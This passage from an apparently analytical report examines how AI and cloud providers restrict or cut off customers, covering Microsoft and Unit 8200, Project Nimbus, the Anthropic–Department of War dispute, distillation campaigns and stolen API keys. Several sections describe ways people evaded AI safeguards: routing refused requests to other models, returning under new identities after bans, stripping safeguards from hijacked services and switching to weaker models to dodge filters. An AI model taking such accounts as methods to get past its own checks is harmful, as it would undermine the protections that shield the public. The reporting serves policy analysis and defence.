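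EFF called the suspension "long overdue" and asked Microsoft to publish its findings in full. It also questioned the choice of Covington, the law firm conducting the new inquiry, because by EFF's account the same firm had carried out the earlier review that found no evidence of harm. That would mean Covington had to judge whether its own earlier work was inadequate. Covington did find evidence supporting the allegations, but Microsoft published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check why the first review missed it.

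In July 2025, before the recordings became public, 60 investors holding $80 million of Microsoft's shares asked it to review how it monitored customers' misuse of AI. A newer shareholder proposal, published by IPJC, a faith-based group in Seattle, would have the board report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks work. Its supporters point out that The Guardian, not Microsoft, discovered the misuse, and argue that Microsoft may be missing other cases. The history of the May 2025 review considerably strengthens that argument. The proposal overstates one point by saying that Microsoft "confirmed" the newspaper's claims in June 2026, since Microsoft has confirmed only parts of them.

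A broader cutoff would have addressed the criticism that Microsoft's was too narrow, but it would probably have sent more of the ministry's work to Amazon and Google. The rights groups seem to have pressed those companies too for this reason. EFF urged both to do at least as much as Microsoft had, and reported in October 2025 that neither had given a substantive response. If the estimates in Globes are right, Amazon and Google gained business from Microsoft's decision, which gives them little incentive to follow it.

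Israeli critics saw the cutoff as a security threat. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation in Jerusalem, warned that even when the servers are in Israel, "the kill switch sits abroad". It expected the same weakness to spread from intelligence to command systems as the military moved more of its work to the cloud.

Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford and a former West Bank correspondent for the newspaper Haaretz, argues in Lawfare that technology companies may be among the few bodies able to restrain an abusive surveillance programme. In Berger's view, courts tend to defer to governments on national security and internal watchdogs often fail, especially after an attack like that of 7 October. But Berger also says that a company that has agreed to host an intelligence agency's data must be "extraordinarily cautious" before cutting off access. If such cutoffs become common,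 Berger warns, agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones.

The Israeli ministry does not seem to have drawn that lesson yet. It appears to have moved work to two other American companies, and Globes reports that it still wants a contract with Microsoft. It may have concluded that it needs firmer contracts rather than fewer foreign suppliers. Such contracts would weaken the restraint that Berger hopes companies will provide.

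Berger also asks what Microsoft objects to. If it objects only to hosting the recordings, it can withhold just cloud storage and the AI services applied to them. If it objects to the surveillance itself, it is not obvious why it should keep supplying the same unit with Windows or Excel. Microsoft has not explained how it decides which products to withhold. Berger wants companies to publish clear policies in advance, and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in these decisions.

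## Governments that will not accept a provider's limits

Microsoft could switch off some of Unit 8200's services because its contracts with Israel gave it the power to do so. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a contract with the same government that reportedly denies them that power. In 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department blacklisted it.

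### Project Nimbus

Under Project Nimbus, a contract worth $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israeli government bodies, including the military and the security services. The initial seven-year term ends in about 2028, and the parties can extend it. In October 2025 the three news outlets that had exposed the Unit 8200 recordings reported on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract.

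The Wire, which republished the investigation, reports that Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties, though the report gives no amount. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials wrote these terms because they feared that a foreign court or pressure from employees and shareholders might lead the companies to cut Israel off.

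Part of this was already public by December 2024, when The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* described a 63-page overview of the contract on the Israeli government's own procurement site. The overview states that only the "Adjusted Terms of Service", which Israel had modified, apply to the cloud services. A second document, on other companies' software that Google hosts for Israeli agencies, rules out restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules.

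In December 2020, before Google won the contract, company lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that they would have to accept non-negotiable terms favourable to the Israeli government. Israel could change the contract unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses.

| Disputed point | What the documents and sources indicate | Replies |
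|---|---|---|
| Whether Google's ordinary terms apply | Only the adjusted terms apply | Google says it has been clear about which terms govern the contract, and would not discuss the adjusted ones |
| Whether the companies may suspend Israel for a breach | They may not | Google would not say which demands it accepted; Amazon does not discuss customers without their consent |
| Whether the contract covers sensitive military work | Israel may use any service on offer, and security sources describe extensive army use | Google says the contract is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work |
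| Whether the companies must secretly tell Israel when a foreign court orders them to hand over its data | They must, by sending small coded payments | Both deny evading their legal obligations, and neither said whether it had used the code |

The adjusted terms are the best documented of these points, because Israel published the overview itself. In its usual reply, Google refers to "the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern it", which could mean the adjusted versions. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees in October 2024 that everything on its public cloud is subject to "our" policy and terms, which is harder to reconcile with the adjusted terms. Nobody outside the deal has seen those terms in full, so they may still forbid some uses.

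The evidence for the ban on suspension comes from leaked documents and anonymous sources. The Finance Ministry refused to confirm the details but said that both companies are "bound by stringent contractual obligations" protecting Israel's vital interests. No one involved has denied that the ban exists.

### How a ban on suspension weakens every other sanction

Warnings and deadlines work only if the customer believes the provider may go further. A ban on suspension leaves almost no chance of that, so it no longer matters how severe the sanction would be.

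The penalty has this effect even though a provider could choose to pay it. Suppose hosting the misuse would cost a provider $80 million in lost staff and customers, and suspending the service would cost it $30 million in revenue. The provider would suspend. A $100 million penalty for suspending would raise that second cost to $130 million, so the provider would keep the service running. The customer can work this out too, so it has little reason to respond to a warning.

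The Nimbus terms reportedly also rule out restricting service, the milder step Microsoft took. Google and Amazon could still complain in private, or decline to renew in 2028 if the choice is theirs. They could also cooperate with the authorities, but the coded payments would undermine that. If a US court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, Google would have to send Israel 1,000 shekels within 24 hours of the transfer, an amount based on the US dialling code, 1. Israel would then know about the investigation and could move or delete whatever the investigators had not yet requested. Israeli officials recognised that this arrangement "might collide" with US law.

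The ban also weakens the threat of suspension from providers that never agreed to it. An Israeli agency that Microsoft cuts off can move to a cloud provider that has promised not to suspend it, so it has less to lose from Microsoft's suspension. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings from Azure to Amazon. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these conditions. If so, a provider that keeps the right to suspend customers can lose the sale, which gives its competitors a reason to give up that right.

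Israel had a legitimate interest in some protection from suspension, because a country that runs its tax system or hospitals on a foreign company's cloud cannot risk a mistaken suspension like Railway's. But a contract could guarantee those services and still let the provider switch off a particular military service after an independent finding of serious abuse. The reports mention no such exception.

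EFF wants Google and Amazon to commit to restricting services wherever there is a credible risk of serious harm to human rights, without waiting for proof of misuse. More than a year and a half after EFF's first letters, neither company had given it a substantive answer. If the leaked terms are accurate, neither could make that commitment for Nimbus unless it was ready to break the contract.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

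US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest record of what happened next. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would kill without a person directing it. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model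 after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The blogger thezvi calls that language highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

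The mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

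On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

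President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War and similar users had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying they were "very close". The department still ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

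The government gave Anthropic three days to change its terms. It then required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months while it found another supplier, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. During that period, Anthropic was in a similar position to Google and Amazon under Nimbus, except that the government relied on a threat instead of a contract. The threat may have made no practical difference, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with an orderly handover.

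Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the most Anthropic could earn from the agreement, so a one-in-ten chance of such a loss would cancel out the agreement's whole value.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a hearing. She also found that the law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, which does not describe a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms. Lin left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

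On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the other designation, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to function. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive.

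Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the department would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic shapes through training. This argument is better than the department's original one. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The revised argument did not persuade Lin either, because the department tests each new model before using it and had not explained why testing would miss a problem.

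Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" in this law means something deceptive and subversive. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority's reading does seem broad enough to apply to any developer that trains a model to refuse a lawful military task, even if the developer is open about it.

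Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

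Both rulings stand for now. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the department may exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures. Other agencies can therefore use Claude, and some sought Anthropic's help even during the dispute. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, by about April 2026.

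### Who replaced Anthropic, and on what terms

The department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The change took about a month longer than the planned six because Claude was built into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to plan strikes and choose targets (Punto Informatico, *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*). During that time, the military used Claude in its war with Iran. Even a customer with the Pentagon's resources needed about seven months to replace a deeply embedded model, and it avoided a gap in service because Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the change.

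The department has not said which models replaced Claude. Punto Informatico considers it almost certain that OpenAI's did, and notes that Google and xAI also have contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. After a public backlash, it published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms as it first described them |
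|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy with specific prohibitions | All lawful purposes, consistent with safety and oversight protocols |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons |
| Other limits | Anthropic offered to drop most of them | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores |
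| Where the model runs | On systems Anthropic cannot reach after delivery | Only in the cloud, not on devices in the field |
| How the provider checks | It cannot see how the department uses the model | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety classifiers |

OpenAI's stated limits on surveillance and weapons are close to those the department had rejected from Anthropic. The main difference in the contract is the phrase "all lawful purposes", which The Decoder says leaves much room for interpretation. If the government decided that analysing large amounts of legally purchased data about Americans was lawful, it could argue that OpenAI's contract allowed the practice. Anthropic's ban did not depend on what the law permits, and Amodei's main worry about surveillance was that the law had fallen behind.

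In practice, OpenAI may have more control than Anthropic did. OpenAI argues that its approach protects better than relying mainly on usage policies, and the fact that Anthropic could not see or enforce anything supports that argument. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was criticising a competitor that had just won his customer. A classifier can spot a request to pick a target more easily than it can tell whether a request for data analysis is part of a mass surveillance programme.

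The department therefore gained looser wording, a new supplier and probably closer monitoring. That result is strange if the department mainly feared a supplier's control over its software. The two courts suggest different explanations. The D.C. Circuit's account is that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, and that OpenAI accepted the term. Lin's account is that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them. Both motives could have played a part.

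There is no public evidence that the department used Claude for either prohibited purpose, or that it has since used another company's model for one, so only a contract is known to have moved from Anthropic. Michael has also described the limits as wider than they were. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for weapons development. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from an outlet sympathetic to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted.

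### When the customer rejects the rule itself

A remediation period suits an ordinary breach, in which the customer accepts the rule and the two sides argue about whether the customer broke it and how to repair the damage. It would have achieved nothing here, because Anthropic had not accused the department of breaking the company's limits. The department wanted the limits removed, and no audit or deadline could settle that. Israel had removed most of its suppliers' power to object before it ran anything on their machines.

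The department's position has some merit. An elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. A commander also needs to know in advance what a tool will do. Anthropic tried to meet this concern by offering exceptions, and according to Michael, its leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request one. Michael saw this as a demand for a role in approving military operations, though a business customer might welcome the flexibility. A list of exceptions agreed in advance would have avoided the need to call, but would have required Anthropic to decide about situations it could not foresee.

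Israel could offer Google and Amazon a large contract with penalties, but it could not stop them from doing business with anyone else, whereas the US government could threaten Anthropic's sales to other companies. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The injunction limited the damage, and Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer might have gone out of business before it could win in court.

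Providers have the most influence over a government before they sign, when they can still refuse the work or insist on a narrow right to restrict it. Even then, a large enough buyer can set the terms for a whole market. Hegseth's January order applies to every company that sells AI services to the department, so the department can make looser rules a condition of the sale instead of searching for a supplier that already has them.

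## Account bans by AI developers: copied models and cybercrime

Anthropic knows much less about most of the customers it cuts off than it knew about the Department of War, with which it could negotiate. Most sign up online, sometimes under false names, and can quickly open another account. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore usually ban offenders first and consider appeals afterwards.

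### Why developers rarely give notice

A remediation period works only if the customer wants to keep the account. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $50 to set up and earns its owner $8 a day. If the developer bans it after three days, the owner loses $26. If the developer gives 14 days' notice instead, the owner earns $112 and abandons the account with a $62 profit. In a June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware author who signed up with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after a single conversation, so a remediation deadline would not have influenced them.

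A warning also reveals to the offender what the developer has noticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a platform whose operator wrote a test to confirm that requests Claude would refuse went to another model. An operator that methodical could learn a lot from a notice that named the rule and the evidence.

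A ban also alerts the offender, who can see which account stopped working. Developers sometimes watch an account before banning it. When Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in September 2025, it spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Some misuse presumably continued during those days, as it would in a remediation period, but the hackers had no deadline to prepare for.

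These arguments are much weaker for a company like Belo, an Argentine firm that Anthropic cut off by mistake and that wanted its accounts back. But Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, too many for its staff to discuss each ban with the account holder first.

### Distillation and the exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and uses them as training examples. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model often breaks that company's terms.

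Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended that policy to companies operating anywhere if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to develop competing models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the policy as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company and reports that it could affect revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars.

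This exclusion depends on who owns the customer, not on what the customer has done. A remediation period would be pointless, because a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could comply only if its ownership changed.

The exclusion did not end access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports the September figures, which were larger still.

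| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given separately |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given separately |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |

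Many of these accounts belonged to commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models in places where the developers do not sell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it with a new one.

The two Alibaba counts suggest that the traffic grew after Anthropic went to the senators. The first count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million of those exchanges fell within the second period, at least 122 million more took place between 6 June and 31 July, or nearly 2.2 million a day. The bans and the accusation therefore do not seem to have discouraged whoever ran the campaign. Alternatively, Anthropic may have got better at recognising Alibaba's accounts and counted traffic it had previously missed.

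Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its attributions from what it has published. It says it relied on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors. By September it had accused seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi, according to ThePrint.

### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

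In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models through proxy accounts, as covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory, summarised in MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

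The agencies also alleged that the companies sent requests through developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is, Defense One (2026) reports. The companies allegedly also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A ban by one developer closes only some of these routes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and export blacklisting for distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft, according to The Tribune's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Unlike a ban, those penalties would reach the company behind the accounts.

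China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was "a common practice" that American companies use too. It accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, as Rozen and Vicens (2026) report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*. In July, Chinese officials had already told American counterparts privately that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

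The Chinese government is right that distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic itself calls it widely used and legitimate. The narrower complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which the reported Chinese statements do not address. The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

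A ban cannot recover answers that a competitor has already collected, and a useful set can be small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 training examples from them to improve one of Alibaba's models. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that they used fraudulent accounts. At the peak of the alleged Alibaba campaign, each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, so a single account at that rate could collect 5,000 answers in six days. Bans can make campaigns of 100 million exchanges slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop small ones.

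The US agencies also recommended subtly altering answers when a developer suspects malicious distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. The offender receives no warning and has no obvious reason to open a new account. For an honest customer suspected by mistake, this could be worse than a ban. Belo knew that Anthropic had cut it off and could appeal, while a company receiving deliberately worsened answers might build a product on them without finding out.

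### Banned users who came back

The clearest documented case of a banned operator returning involves a platform that gave life-science researchers access to AI models in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated, banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

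Despite the ban, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner companies whose service does not retain customers' data. In response to the ban, the operator also began sending biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic later found that the virus research had advanced and that Claude had helped edit some of the research outputs. Anthropic is still banning accounts connected with the platform as it finds them.

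A second case of banned users returning is less certain. Anthropic traced another reseller, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers, to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The same people may have run the reseller and the banned accounts, or two groups may have rented the same proxies.

According to OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. This followed a refusal rather than a ban, but a ban would probably have had the same result.

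Other offenders spread their work over several models from the start. A Chinese espionage group used a tool that let it query Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as over 4,700 people, while a second company's model suggested replies for paid human workers and a third model made profile pictures. Losing one supplier would do little to hinder the espionage group, which could switch to another model, but it would disrupt the studio more because each of its models had a separate job.

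Microsoft went to court to try to make returning harder. In December 2024 it sued a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members had used stolen customer credentials to enter AI services, including Microsoft's own, and removed some of the safeguards. They resold this access to people who made abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It reported that some members had begun blaming one another, several of them in emails to its lawyers.

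A named defendant has more to lose than the holder of a throwaway account, and seizing a website interrupts everyone who buys from it. The blaming suggests that the lawsuit frightened some members, but it does not show that their customers stopped, because Microsoft did not report how many found another seller. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so a developer could sue only a tiny fraction of the people it bans.

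These cases can't be used to estimate what share of misuse resumes after a ban, because developers report only the returning users they detect and choose their most notable cases, which over-represents persistent offenders.

### Hijacked accounts

Some people get around bans by using someone else's account. In May 2024, researchers at the security company Sysdig named this practice "LLMjacking" and estimated that it could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024). LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

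The bills have grown since. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) covers break-ins that Google's Mandiant division investigated that year. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the intruders' access, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

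The thieves usually start with a stolen cloud credential or an API key, a password that lets software use a model. Some owners accidentally leave their keys in public code. One group of criminals collects the credentials, and another pools them and sells subscriptions. A service called Jet Night charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Someone banned by a developer could therefore pay less for stolen access than for the original account.

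The stolen service is less reliable, however. Jet Night announced several outages, which Google attributes to victims discovering the break-ins and revoking their keys. Sellers can also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, but sent requests to a different model and stole customers' login details.

When an account's keys are stolen, giving the holder time to fix the violation before suspension would be very expensive for them. One supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and cost the account holder nearly $1 million, or roughly $120,000 an hour. At that rate, the 24 hours that Google Cloud's contract allows for an ordinary breach would cost about $3 million. Permanently banning the account would also be wrong, since the holder's only fault was protecting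 a password badly.

Quickly freezing the key is a better response, even when the provider is unsure whether it was stolen. Suppose there is an even chance that a sudden jump in use comes from a customer's successful product launch, and that freezing the key for an hour would cost that customer $20,000. The expected cost is $60,000 for waiting an hour and $10,000 for freezing the key. The freeze may not cost the customer much more than a theft would, because thieves can use up an account's whole allowance, which also locks the owner out.

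The provider should then contact the owner and help clean up. Replacing one key may not be enough, because some intruders create extra accounts for themselves. In one case, they disguised an account as a billing tool. The owner needs access to logs and settings to find these accounts.

Providers often fail to notice the theft. They treat the calls as ordinary use and bill the customer, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). The provider therefore earns money from the theft unless it forgives the charge. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker used a key stolen from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for about three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000.

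Stolen keys also make bans less accurate. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and the requests blended into the owners' normal traffic. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer that banned every account used in these attacks would have banned the keys' owners, and the attackers would have switched to other stolen keys.

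### Models that no provider can switch off

A banned user can also download an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer then can't cut the user off, though a cloud company can if the user rents chips. The largest known move of this kind came after OpenAI decided in July 2024 to block China. Chinese programmers "shrugged" and relied on open models instead, at first mostly Meta's, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. Over the following year, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models that ranked among the world's best. Most of those programmers were presumably doing ordinary work, so the episode shows how easily users can switch but not how much misuse moved with them. The block also gave Chinese AI developers a larger market at home.

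It is uncertain how much capability a banned user loses by switching to an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate uses general benchmarks, and the gap could be wider for hacking or biology. Running a leading open model also requires expensive chips. Google's researchers call the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI.

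Criminals still seem to value closed models, since they pay for stolen access when they could download open models for free. The average advertised price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled during 2026. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Convenience explains some of this demand, because using a subscription is easier than running a model. The price rise is weak evidence that bans have made accounts scarce, because Google saw more sellers as well as more buyers.

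The best evidence that blocked users lose capability when they switch models comes from a case involving only Anthropic's models. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help, substantially less than a more capable model would have given. Anthropic has an interest in believing that its safeguards work, but those two models could not do expert-level biology.

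A weaker model can still increase harm if it refuses less. Suppose a banned user switches to an open model that is 70% as useful as the old one but answers every harmful request, while the old model answered half. Harm after the switch is 0.7 × 1 / 0.5 = 1.4 times its old level. If the user had already found ways to get the old model to answer 90% of such requests, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, and harm falls. Developers probably most often ban users who have found such workarounds, because a user whom the model keeps refusing has done less to attract a ban.

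Distillation could shrink the capability gap. Anthropic warns that if companies copy its models' abilities and release the results openly, those abilities will spread without its safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to say this, but the mechanism is plausible. NDTV's report notes that distillation copies selected skills but not a leading model's full capabilities, so the gap would probably close faster for some kinds of misuse than for others.

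### Warnings between developers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told the other AI companies how the studio was using their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps avoided detection in their stores. After banning the virus research platform, it informed the affected developers, but the operator still found more permissive models to use.

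The US agencies want this sharing to include cloud platforms and resellers, because the companies they accuse spread requests across all of them. Its least cooperative member limits how well the arrangement works. The publisher of an open-weight model also has no account to close, even if it receives the warning.

Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic had passed on its suspicions about Belo and other developers had banned the company automatically, a backup provider would not have helped. Offenders can invent names, so developers exchange internet addresses and other technical traces, but these can point to victims. In one intrusion that Google investigated, the attacker worked from inside a victim's cloud account, so the attacks came from the victim's legitimate addresses. A developer that receives such a warning has good reason to examine the account and to freeze a key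 that someone is using for an attack, but it needs its own evidence before banning the account holder.

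## Chinese firms, rented Nvidia chips and the US remote-access rule

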